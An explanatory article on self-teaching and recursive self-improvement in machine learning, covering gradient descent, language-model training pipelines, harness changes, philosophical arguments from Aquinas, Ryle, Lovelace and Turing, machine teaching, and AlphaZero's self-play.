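# Self-teaching and recursive self-improvement in machine learning systems

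## How training changes a system, and who supplies each part

In machine learning, self-teaching means that a system supplies for itself some of what a teacher would otherwise supply: the problems, the answers or the marks. Recursive self-improvement is the stronger idea that the results of one round of improvement feed into the next, though researchers disagree about what else the term requires. People apply these terms to game-playing programs that practise against themselves, language models that train on their own answers, agents that rewrite their own code, and AI systems that help to build their successors. These systems do very different amounts of the work themselves, and judging how much requires knowing what ordinary training consists of and who normally does each part.

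### One step of learning

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes those numbers so that the formula gives better answers.

Suppose a model computes y = wx, with a single weight w that starts at 1. Someone supplies one example, in which the right answer for x = 2 is 6. The model outputs 2. Engineers choose a loss, a function that measures the error as a number that grows as answers get worse. With squared error, the loss here is (2 − 6)² = 16.

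The gradient is how fast the loss changes as w rises. Here it is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16, and the minus sign means that a larger w would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6. The model now gives 5.2, and the loss drops from 16 to 0.64. A second step takes w to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3.

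A step in the right direction can still make the model worse if it is too large. With a step size of 0.3, w would have risen to 5.8 and the error to 31.36. Training a large network works the same way, except that the computer finds the slopes for billions of weights at once and averages them over many examples.

### Five parts of a learning process

This small case has all five parts that learning needs. People supplied them, and the machine did the arithmetic. The first part is an example to learn from, the pair (2, 6). The second is an evaluator, squared error, which scores the answer. The third is an update rule, gradient descent with a step of 0.1, which turns the score into a change of the weight. The fourth is a choice of what to practise next, here the same pair again. The fifth is a decision about which changes to keep, which is trivial for the step to 2.6 but not for the step to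 5.8.

Researchers at SII and Xinxu AI use a shorter list in *No Second Run* (2026), an account of AI agents helping to train a large model. Their improvement loop has four steps: propose a change, run it, measure the result, and update by keeping what scored higher. The last step combines the update rule with the decision to keep, but the two are worth separating because different parties often supply them. For example, gradient descent changes the weights repeatedly with nobody watching, while a team of people may choose which saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) to release to users.

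Evaluators also differ in how far one can trust them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word "verifier" for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness, such as a formal proof checker. It calls a learned or prompted scorer without that guarantee a "judge". The rules of a game settle who won, so they count as a verifier within that game. A software test suite is harder to classify because it checks only the situations that someone thought of testing. Much of the literature uses "verifier" for almost any automatic scorer.

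Who supplies the five parts depends on the kind of learning. In supervised learning, people attach the right answer to every example, as in the worked step. In self-supervised learning, the computer hides part of the data and the model has to predict it. For text, the hidden part is usually the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. This is called "self-supervised" because no one has to label the data, but the right answers still come from whoever wrote the text. If a model has to continue "the capital of France is", training compares its prediction with what the writer put next.

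Reinforcement learning works from a score for the outcome, the reward, and nobody has to show the system the right action. The standard objective for language models, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) sets it out, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(o)\,]$$

where θ stands for the weights, q is a question from a set D, o is an output that the model π produces for that question, and r is the reward. Training pushes the average reward up. The formula is handy for seeing who supplies what: o comes from the system itself, so reinforcement learning always has a home-made ingredient, while D and r usually come from outside.

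| | Supervised | Self-supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples or experience | Inputs with answers that people attached | Existing text, mostly from human writers | The system's own attempts |
| Evaluator | Distance from the attached answer | Distance from the token that really came next | A reward from rules, tests, reference answers or a model of human preferences |
| Update rule | Gradient descent, as engineers set it up | Gradient descent, as engineers set it up | A method, again the engineers' choice, that makes well-scored attempts likelier |
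| What to practise next | Engineers assemble the dataset | Engineers set the mix of sources | Engineers choose the tasks; the system's actions decide what it meets within them |
| Which changes to keep | Engineers compare checkpoints on examples held back from training | Engineers compare checkpoints on benchmarks | Engineers compare checkpoints on benchmarks |

The table shows who usually supplies each part. The machine supplies some of these parts itself in self-play, where a system provides its own opponents or problems, and in self-training, where a model trains on its own outputs.

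### The making of a language model

Language models go through all three kinds of learning in turn, and two openly documented families show in some detail how the work is divided. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six more from the Institute of Foundation Models, the largest with about 379 billion weights.

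Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing. The model learns to predict the next token in a body of text, which runs to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3 and 15.1 trillion for the largest K2-Horizon model. A shorter stage follows, using more carefully selected material with more mathematics, code and long documents. By this point the model has learned a lot but is still poor at following instructions.

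The K2 Team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining, so the text used to correct a current model's predictions is quite often written by another model. People still built the pipelines and chose the mix of training data. For K2-Horizon, they chose it by using smaller experiments to predict how each candidate mix would score at full scale.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are requests paired with good responses. The model learns to answer in the same form. Here too, the demonstrations need not come from people. For example, the demonstrations for Olmo 3's reasoning model include synthetic examples with long chains of reasoning.

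Reinforcement learning comes next, and it has two main varieties. The older one is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the model writes several responses to a prompt, people rank them, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ranking. They then use the reward model's scores to train the language model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Developers can replace the human rankers with another language model, which is cheaper but may pass on that model's biases.

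The newer variety uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the output, for instance by comparing it with a reference answer. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) found that this approach was still largely confined to formal settings such as mathematics. The K2 Team has since applied automatic scoring to search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It trained a separate expert model for each, then merged the five sets of weights into one. The team calls all its scorers verifiers, though a scorer for knowledge work probably cannot offer the same guarantee as a proof checker.

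Under the formula above, a model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt, because all the rewards are the same. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares reinforcement learning to sculpture, since it reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes. Whatever the system "discovers" at this stage starts from the range of behaviour that earlier stages gave it.

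People make many of the remaining decisions, including what a model practises next and which version to keep. When reinforcement learning on mathematics left the smallest K2-Horizon model's outputs with too little variety, the team switched to alternating rounds of mathematics and coding. The Olmo team ran its middle stage of training twice in parallel, merged the results and used evaluations to choose the final checkpoint. The largest Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors from the start of training to its evaluation, but Ettinger and colleagues stress that this figure mostly reflects running a recipe they already had, and finding that recipe took additional time.

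After training, developers normally freeze the weights and release the model. Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of telling a chatbot that it did a good job, which has no effect on its weights. One obstacle to updating the weights continually is that new training tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Some models, however, keep learning almost continuously after deployment. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions users accept or reject, and releases new versions during the day. For its coding agent, Composer, Cursor reports a new checkpoint every five hours. In this kind of training, users still supply the evaluation by pressing or not pressing a key.

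### Changes outside the weights, and changes that do not last

Most people use a model inside a harness, also called scaffolding. This is the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn a text predictor into an agent, a system that takes actions, looks at the results and continues. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, the model's weights and the scaffold around them. Either can change while the other stays fixed.

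The harness can greatly affect a model's performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. With the same weights, the model scored 38.3% when the harness retained its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it.

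OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but the benchmark's organisers later saw a similar gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a newer model scored 62.7% in the organisers' standard harness and 98.6% in one that used OpenAI's memory features, both at the maximum reasoning setting. So readers can't tell from a report that "the AI got better" whether the model or the harness changed, or who changed it.

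*SIA* (2026) describes two camps in research on automatic improvement, with little overlap between them. One rewrites the harness around a fixed model, and the other updates the model's weights inside a fixed harness. The paper's system does both without further human help once someone has given it a task specification and a verifier.

Changes also differ in how long they last. A model may draft an answer, find a mistake in it and write a better one, but none of this is kept after the conversation ends. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes test-time scaling, in which a system gets better results by using more computation on the current question, typically without lasting change, from test-time learning, in which the system's state changes during use. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*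 separates short-term memory, which holds the history of a single run, from long-term memory, which the harness stores elsewhere and retrieves in later sessions. Chen, Wang and Qu rank changes by persistence: revised outputs last only for the episode, weight changes during use last for a session, and changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely. Changes from a full round of training stay in the weights of every copy.

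### Better according to what

Chen, Wang and Qu define self-improvement broadly, as a system taking part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, with some evaluator defining "better". Ren and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the signal for the change must come from the agent's own activity and the change must be a lasting one to the weights or scaffold. A model that corrects its draft meets the broad definition but not the strict one. GPT-5.6 Sol's jump from 13.3% to 38.3% meets neither, since OpenAI's staff changed the settings and the model had no part in it. The broad definition is more convenient for comparing very different systems, as long as each comparison also states what changed and for how long.

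The definition needs the clause about the evaluator because the arithmetic of a change doesn't determine whether it is an improvement. In the earlier example, moving the single weight from 1 to 2.6 was an improvement only because the right answer for x = 2 was 6. If the right answer had been 2, the same change would have made the system worse, raising the error from 0 to 10.24.

The same thing happens with real systems, though less visibly. Chen, Wang and Qu discuss a study in which nine language models revised their own drafts of literary translations across seven language pairs. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. Faithfulness to the original improved less, and less consistently. Scoring the prose would therefore show more self-improvement than checking the meaning.

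*No Second Run* goes further and asserts that "without an external signal there is no reliable improvement". It presents this as a precondition for any improvement loop, not a finding from its own training run, so the claim still needs to be tested case by case. The run does show how hard it can be to find a good signal. The researchers were pretraining a model for others to develop further, and they found that benchmark rankings at that stage did not carry over after fine-tuning. A team could even raise a model's score before fine-tuning but lower it afterwards, for example by mixing fine-tuning material into pretraining too early. So the researchers gave checkpoints a small amount of fine-tuning before evaluating them.

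## What it takes to teach oneself

Thomas Aquinas held a formal debate on teaching in the 1250s, which survives as *Question Eleven* of his *Disputed Questions on Truth*. One of its four articles asks whether someone can be called his own teacher. Aquinas answers no, for a reason that applies about as well to a computer program as to a human student.

### Aquinas's argument

The argument fits into four lines:

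1. A teacher must already have the knowledge that he causes in the learner.
2. The learner does not yet have that knowledge.
3. Nobody can have and lack the same knowledge at the same time.
4. So nobody can be his own teacher.

Aquinas accepts that people find things out alone, which he calls discovery. The discoverer starts from general principles he already grasps, applies them to a particular matter, reaches a conclusion, and goes on from there to others. He is a cause of his own knowledge, but Aquinas doesn't call him a teacher because he starts without the conclusion.

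This depends on a strict idea of what a teacher must have. Aquinas distinguishes causes that contain the whole of their effect from causes that contain only part of it. His example of a partial cause is a warm medicine, which has warmth, a part of health, but not health itself. General principles are also partial causes. Someone who knows the axioms of geometry has the theorems only in the sense that they follow from the axioms, whereas a geometry teacher must know the theorems explicitly, in the form the pupil is to learn them.

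Aquinas answers the objection that an ignorant person should be able to teach himself, since a sick doctor can heal himself. He replies that the doctor lacks health but heals with the art of medicine, which he still has, whereas a teacher works with the same knowledge that the learner lacks. The reply suggests a case that Aquinas doesn't pursue there, in which someone is ignorant of a subject but skilled at finding things out. That person is in the doctor's position, and so is a program with an update rule and a store of data, since it has a method for getting knowledge that it doesn't yet have. In Aquinas's terms, such a program learns by discovery.

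Aquinas's weakest premise is probably that a teacher must know what the pupil comes to know. A supervisor can give a doctoral student an unsolved problem, steer her away from unpromising approaches and still count as her teacher when she solves it. Aquinas could answer that the supervisor taught her how to do research, which he did know, and that she discovered the solution herself. That is reasonable, but his conclusion then depends partly on how one divides the credit.

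The words "at the same time" also allow an exception. Someone who learned Latin at school, forgot it and relearned it from his own notes had his younger self as a teacher. But he recovered only what he had once known, and he had first learned it from somebody else. The exception is therefore of little use to a system that is supposed to become better than it has ever been.

### Ryle's thinker

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had a broader idea of self-teaching. He wanted to know what a person is doing when he sits still and thinks. According to the London Review of Books' *Ryle remembered*, Ryle felt he had left this question unanswered in *The Concept of Mind*, where he attacked the idea that intelligent action needs a silent inner process to monitor it.

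In *Thinking and Self-Teaching*, Ryle (1971) proposes that thinking uses the ordinary tools of teaching for a different purpose. A teacher asks a question or draws a diagram because he knows where it will lead the pupil. A thinker tries the same kind of question or diagram on himself, on paper or in his head, to find out whether it leads anywhere. Ryle thinks this can sometimes remove the thinker's ignorance, just as teaching can sometimes remove a pupil's.

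The first few odd numbers always add up to a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. To show why, a teacher would draw one dot, wrap three more around it in an L shape to make a two-by-two square, then wrap five more around that. Someone working alone might arrange the dots in a line, then in a pyramid, then in columns, before trying the L. A teacher could use any of these arrangements with some pupil, but the person working alone finds out which one explains the pattern only after trying it.

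Aquinas and Ryle would largely agree that the thinker began without the answer and reached it by his own effort. They differ on whether teaching requires knowing in advance that the lesson will work. Ryle drops that requirement, but his thinker still needs an evaluator, some way to tell when a diagram has worked. Someone who couldn't tell a proof from a muddle would either keep drawing dots or stop at a bad explanation and believe it.

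### A threshold on a line

Aquinas also thought that learning by discovery shows more skill in the learner, but that a teacher who knows the whole subject can bring a pupil to it faster than the pupil could get there from general principles. Computer scientists have since measured this advantage in a field called machine teaching. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines the field's problem as finding the best training set when the learning algorithm and the target are already known, the reverse of the usual problem in machine learning.

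His simplest example is a line from 0 to 1 with a threshold somewhere on it. Points below the threshold are labeled 0, and points at or above it are labeled 1. The learner has to locate the threshold to within 0.01.

If the learner gets labelled points at random, it has to wait until two of them fall close together on either side of the threshold. The average spacing between n random points is about 1/n, so the learner needs on the order of 100 examples.

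A learner that can choose its own points does much better. Suppose the threshold is at 0.37. The learner asks for the label at 0.5 and gets a 1, so the threshold is in the lower half. It asks at 0.25 and gets a 0, so the threshold is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each question halves the remaining interval. The next five questions are at 0.375, 0.3125, 0.34375, 0.359375 and 0.3671875. After these seven questions, the threshold must be between about 0.367 and 0.375, an interval of width 1/128, or just under 0.008.

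A teacher who knows that the threshold is at 0.37 needs only two examples, 0.365 labeled 0 and 0.375 labeled 1. Any learner that fits both has to place the threshold between them. The teacher's advantage grows with the precision required. For an error of 0.001, *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) says that a learner needs about 1,000 random examples, or about 10 if it chooses which points to ask about, while the teacher still needs only two.

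The learner can't skip the seven questions and pick the two examples itself, because it doesn't know where on the line to put them. It does know what a good pair looks like. Zhu and colleagues point out that a learner can know the structure of the best lesson, and could even explain it to an inexperienced teacher: to teach a threshold of 0.3, show a 0 at 0.29 and a 1 at 0.31. But if the learner picks two points 0.01 apart at random, the threshold will lie between them only about one time in a hundred.

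Counting shows that no cleverer method can close the gap. If the line is divided into 100 slots of width 0.01, two yes-or-no answers can't single out one slot, because they have only four possible outcomes. Six answers have 64 and seven have 128, so the learner needs at least seven. The teacher needs only two examples because it chooses their positions knowing the answer, so the positions carry information as well as the labels. A learner that picks its own points already knows their positions and learns only from the labels. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) describes the difference as an active learner having to explore while a teacher can guide.

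These figures come from an ideal case and shouldn't be taken as typical. A false answer to the first question would make the halving learner discard the half that contains the threshold. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) cautions that exponential savings from choosing one's own questions typically appear only for fairly simple kinds of rule and under favourable noise conditions. A good teacher's advantage can also shrink. In a study of human learners that Zhu presented in 2015, people who trained on a specially designed set got 72.5% of test items right, against 69.8% for people who trained on random examples. The difference was statistically significant, but modest compared with the reduction from 100 examples to two in the ideal case.

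Knowing the answer isn't always enough for a teacher, either. In the earlier worked example, y = wx, a learner that only minimises its error gets the right weight, w = 3, from the single example x = 2, y = 6. A learner that also penalises large weights, minimising (2w − y)² + w², gets w = 2.4 from the same example. To get it to 3, the teacher has to claim that the answer is 7.5. Zhu and colleagues use this kind of case to show that the best lesson depends on how the learner learns.

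A self-teaching program could quite easily meet the requirement of knowing how the learner learns, because engineers can give it a complete description of its own update rule. No human teacher knows that much about a pupil. But engineers can't tell the program where the threshold is without doing the teaching themselves.

### When one part knows what another does not

An obvious objection to Aquinas's argument is that a person or program has parts, and one part may have knowledge that another lacks. This involves no contradiction, because the two parts are distinct.

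Aquinas considered whether a person can be his own teacher. In his psychology, the "agent intellect" is the active power of the mind that draws general concepts out of experience. An objector proposes that this power does more to produce knowledge than any outside speaker, so a pupil who has it is his own teacher. Aquinas replies that the agent intellect doesn't contain the knowledge completely beforehand, as a teacher does. His reply rules out the agent intellect as the teacher, but leaves open whether a system teaches itself when one of its parts does hold the knowledge explicitly.

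Systems that teach themselves are easy to find, and many are unimpressive. If one member of a school's staff speaks French and teaches the others, one could say that the school taught itself French, but this doesn't explain where the first speaker learned it. Almost any system teaches itself if one draws its boundary widely enough, so self-teaching is interesting only if one fixes the boundary in advance and the knowledge arises inside it.

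A small change to the threshold example shows how that could happen. Let the threshold be the positive number whose square is 0.5, and give the learner a part that can multiply. The learner can then compute the labels itself. At 0.5 the square is 0.25, which is too small, so the label is 0. At 0.75 the square is 0.5625, so the label is 1. After seven multiplications, the learner has narrowed the threshold, which is about 0.707, to between about 0.703 and 0.711. The multiplying part could compute every label without containing that number. This is still discovery by Aquinas's standard, and it is self-teaching by Ryle's.

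Once the program's first process has found the threshold, it can choose two examples and use them to train a second learner in the same system. This is teaching even by Aquinas's standard, because the first process explicitly stores the threshold, which the second lacks. The system as a whole has then discovered something and taught it to one of its own parts.

For a system to count as teaching itself, the first part has to get its knowledge without relying on the second part already having it. The first part also has to be able to change the second, and knowing the update rule helps with this. The whole system should gain something from the lesson, since otherwise it merely stores one fact in two places. With a single threshold, the only gain is that the second part can answer without redoing the multiplications. The gain can be much larger when finding answers is slow and the second part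 learns a pattern that also covers new cases, as in game-playing programs that train a fast network on the results of a slow search.

None of this makes the answer correct. If the multiplying part wrongly tested for a square of 0.6, the program would settle near 0.775, with an equally narrow final gap and equal agreement between the two parts. Agreement between parts of a system is weak evidence of correctness when they all depend on the same check.

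Luntley (2023), a philosopher of education, would object to the escape at a more basic level. He takes learning to be something a person does and goes through as a subject, rather than a process in their cognitive machinery. If a blow to the head happened to improve someone's memory, that wouldn't be learning. By the same reasoning, a system might not be learning when one of its modules adjusts another.

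It is hard to say what "going through it as a subject" would mean for a threshold-finding program, and most machine-learning researchers don't use the idea. They compare what the system can do before and after a change. Luntley's example shows that this comparison can't be the whole test, because a program also does better after its owner buys a faster processor. Ren and colleagues require the signal for a change to come from the agent's own activity. This rules out both the blow to the head and the new processor, but doesn't settle whether the agent is a subject.

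### The programmer's share

Even if a program finds the threshold with nobody answering its questions, a person wrote the instructions for halving the interval, and perhaps that person deserves the credit. Ada Lovelace made the classic form of this objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

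In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can't originate anything. He asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work was more than the growth of a seed that teaching had planted, or the result of following well-known general principles. He also considered a weaker version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, because people who set up a process don't automatically foresee everything that follows from it.

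Turing estimated that about sixty people working at his speed could write an intelligent program directly in fifty years if they never threw anything away (Hall, 2007, *Self-improving AI*). He suggested instead writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Hall estimates that educating such a machine for 20 years would take less than 1% of the effort of programming the adult mind directly.

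Turing's child machine is a good reply to Lovelace, because much of what the adult machine knew would come from its education rather than its program. But it is a poor example of self-teaching, because it relies on a human teacher to reward it, punish it and give it instructions, even though Turing expected this teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine.

The argument resumed ten years later in the journal *Science*. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers. Arthur Samuel replied in the same journal a few months later. He was well placed to do so, having written a program that learned to play draughts (checkers) better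 than he did.

Samuel nevertheless took Lovelace's side. Barring malfunctions, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules that the programmer laid down. He was willing to imagine programs that change their own rules, change how they change them, or design better machines, but he maintained that they could do none of this until somebody had told them how. He doesn't seem to have softened towards Wiener, either. In later comments on another of Wiener's essays, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel refers to Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

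Whether Samuel was right depends on what "put in" means. If it covers everything that follows from the instructions, the claim is true, but the same standard would imply that whoever wrote down the axioms of arithmetic put in every theorem about numbers, and that no later mathematician discovered anything. If it covers only what the programmer explicitly supplied, his own program is a counterexample. Samuel gave it a list of features of a draughts position that might matter, but he didn't know how much weight each one deserved and left the program to determine that.

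Aquinas's distinction applies to programmers as well as to learners. Samuel had the good weights only in the way that someone with the axioms has the theorems, so by Aquinas's standard he was not his program's teacher in draughts. He was more like someone who supplied the principles from which it made its discoveries. The credit objection shows that the method and the aim were his, which matters a good deal for who is responsible for what a machine does, but it doesn't show that he taught the program the specific things it found out.

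Programmers also supply assumptions, which are easy to overlook. The halving learner assumes that the line has exactly one threshold. If the labels could switch back and forth anywhere, a 1 at 0.5 would be no evidence about the label at 0.6, and seven questions would reveal the labels of only seven points. Hall describes a general form of this argument, in which every learning system needs a built-in bias towards some answers, and a stronger bias makes learning faster but narrower. Jerry Fodor raised a related puzzle in philosophy when he argued that one can't learn a new concept by testing hypotheses about it, since stating the hypothesis already requires the concept. Luntley thinks the resulting bootstrapping problem is more serious than it looks. The halving learner illustrates the puzzle because it could represent a threshold at 0.37 before it asked anything, and it learned that this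 threshold, out of all those it could represent, was right or near enough.

Hall found the same trade-off in the history of the field up to 2007. Programs that learned from experience could do so only within an area their makers had marked out, while more general programs "learned" mostly by having people program them. Language models have since blurred that division by learning from experience across a very wide area, but much more knowledge goes into them than was in Samuel's list of features.

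### Misleading names

Researchers can prejudge these questions by the names they give their programs. Drew McDermott, himself an AI researcher, complained about this in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), where he called such names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names his program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show, and is likely to mislead himself first. McDermott suggested calling the loop something like G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that it understood. He thought the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, would have caused less needless excitement if it had been called the Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher.

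Melanie Mitchell repeated the warning in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and extended it to the names of benchmarks. When a program beats the human score on a test with "reading" or "understanding" in its title, headlines tend to report that it reads better than people do, though it has only outscored them on that test. She also had doubts about the word "learning", because we expect people to be able to use what they have learned in different circumstances, and the machine-learning systems she had in mind often couldn't.

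McDermott's remedy works well on self-teaching. Suppose the threshold program has a component called TEACHER, which chooses what the learner looks at next. Its code averages the two ends of the remaining interval, but its name suggests that it has knowledge to pass on. If it were called MIDPOINT, nobody would think it knew the answer, and the program would still find the threshold in seven steps.

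A suggestive name does less harm when it is defined. In machine teaching, a teacher is whatever chooses training data to lead a learner to a target. It need not resemble a human teacher in any other way. Zhu and colleagues, for example, apply the word to a spammer who sends a spam filter emails designed to train it to let his messages through.

### Senses of "teaches itself"

The phrase "teaches itself" covers at least six different arrangements. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and illustrates each one with the threshold. Real systems don't always follow this order. For example, a program may check its own answers to problems that people chose for it.

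| Sense | What the system contributes | What people or other outside sources contribute | On the line from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns unattended | The computing | The examples, the right answers and the method | It reads 100 labelled points from a file |
| It learns from its own attempts | The attempts | A score for each attempt | It proposes a threshold and receives a score for how close it came |
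| It chooses what to learn from | The questions | The answers | It asks for labels at seven points |
| It checks its own answers | The questions and the checking | The rule behind the check | It squares seven numbers to find the one whose square is 0.5 |
| One part teaches another what it has found out | The discovery and the lesson | The rule behind the check, the aim and the method of learning | The part that found the threshold picks two examples for a second learner |
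| It sets its own aims and methods | The aim, the check and the method of learning | The materials it started with | It decides that the threshold is worth finding and works out how to find it |

Aquinas would accept only the fifth of these as teaching, and only for the step in which one part instructs another. Ryle's thinker fits the fourth. Even human beings may not meet the sixth, because they don't choose the abilities they are born with and get many of their aims from others.

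A system can move from asking for answers to checking them only in subjects where a rule can decide whether an answer is right. The program could find the number whose square is 0.5 because it could check each guess by multiplication. If the points on the line were drafts of a poem, ordered from worst to best, and the threshold marked where they became worth publishing, nobody could write down a rule for labeling them. The program would have to ask people or rely on its own opinion of the drafts.

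## Learning from games and problems a system sets itself

Board games suit self-teaching because a computer can determine the winner on its own. Self-play, in which a program supplies its own opponents or problems, is almost as old as machine learning. Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s learned partly from games against a copy of itself. It scored each position twice, once directly with a formula and once by looking several moves ahead and applying the formula there. It then adjusted the formula to bring the direct score closer to the look-ahead score. Because both scores came from the same formula, the program could have made them agree perfectly by rating every position as equal. Samuel guarded against this by holding constant the part of the formula that counted pieces.

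In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM relied on the results of the games instead. His backgammon program, TD-Gammon, used a neural network to estimate the chance of winning. After each move, the program moved its previous estimate towards the new one, and at the end of the game it moved the last estimate towards the actual result. The first version started with random weights and a plain description of the board. After about 300,000 games against itself, it played roughly as well as the best earlier backgammon programs. Later versions, helped by features that Tesauro had designed, came close to the best human players.

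Nobody managed to write good rules of thumb for Go, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), so Go programs had to learn how to judge a position. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned this at first from databases of human games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned it from self-play alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. Earlier chess programs had also learned from self-play. One of them, Meep, won 13 of 15 games against international masters, but it judged positions using features designed by people, which AlphaZero does not use.

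### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, written **p**, and a forecast of the result, v, which runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The weights are random at first, so both outputs are worthless. Learning then repeats four steps:

1. The network proposes moves for the current position by giving each one a probability.
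2. The search improves on the proposal by exploring 800 continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. When a continuation reaches a new position, the network forecasts the result, unless the game is over and the rules give it. The share of the 800 continuations that began with each move becomes a new set of probabilities, **π**.
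3. The program picks a move according to **π** and carries on in the same way for both sides until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. Gradient descent changes the weights so that **p** moves closer to **π**, and v closer to z.

The loss for one position is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and forecasts a result of 0.1. Of the search's 800 continuations, 160 begin with the first move, 560 with the second and 80 with the third, so **π** is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The player to move goes on to win, so z is 1.

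The first term is the squared error of the forecast, (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and lowering it pushes the forecast up. The second term measures how badly the network's probabilities match the search's. Here it is 0.2 × 0.69 + 0.7 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 1.61, or about 1.14. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.80, if the network gave exactly the search's probabilities, so gradient descent shifts probability from the first move to the second. The third term is a constant c times the sum of the squares of all the weights θ. It discourages large weights, which usually helps a network handle positions it wasn't trained on.

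The updated network guides the search in the next games. In AlphaGo Zero, each newly trained version first played the best earlier one and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of their games. AlphaZero drops this test and always plays with the latest weights.

### Training time and results

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game and then played 100-game matches at one minute per move.

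| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games against itself | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Time to overtake an earlier program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |
| Opponent in the match | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training |
| Wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

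The training time in hours understates how much computation was involved. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks. A single chip would have needed about five years to generate the chess games alone.

Stockfish and Elmo were the champion programs of their games, but AlphaZero ran on different hardware, so the matches don't isolate the effect of the learning method. The number of positions each program examined is probably more informative. Stockfish examined 70 million a second and AlphaZero 80,000, so AlphaZero's strength must have come largely from choosing the right positions to examine. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that DeepMind later trained for much longer, and Silver and colleagues didn't train AlphaZero for that long. But AlphaZero won without a piece of human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had used, which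 is that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change what a Go position means.

AlphaZero also rediscovered much of what people knew about chess. Silver and colleagues reported that during training it found and frequently played each of the 12 openings most common in a large online database of human games.

### Search as the network's teacher

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls this kind of arrangement expert iteration. A slow search is the expert, and a fast network is the apprentice that learns to imitate the search's choices and then guides the next search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero the same way, with search as the step that improves on the network's play.

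Anthony and colleagues tested both halves of the cycle in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They first trained a network to imitate a plain search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. The network won 87 of 162 games against that search without looking ahead. They then used the network to guide the search, and the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. The network doubled the time each search took, but a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original.

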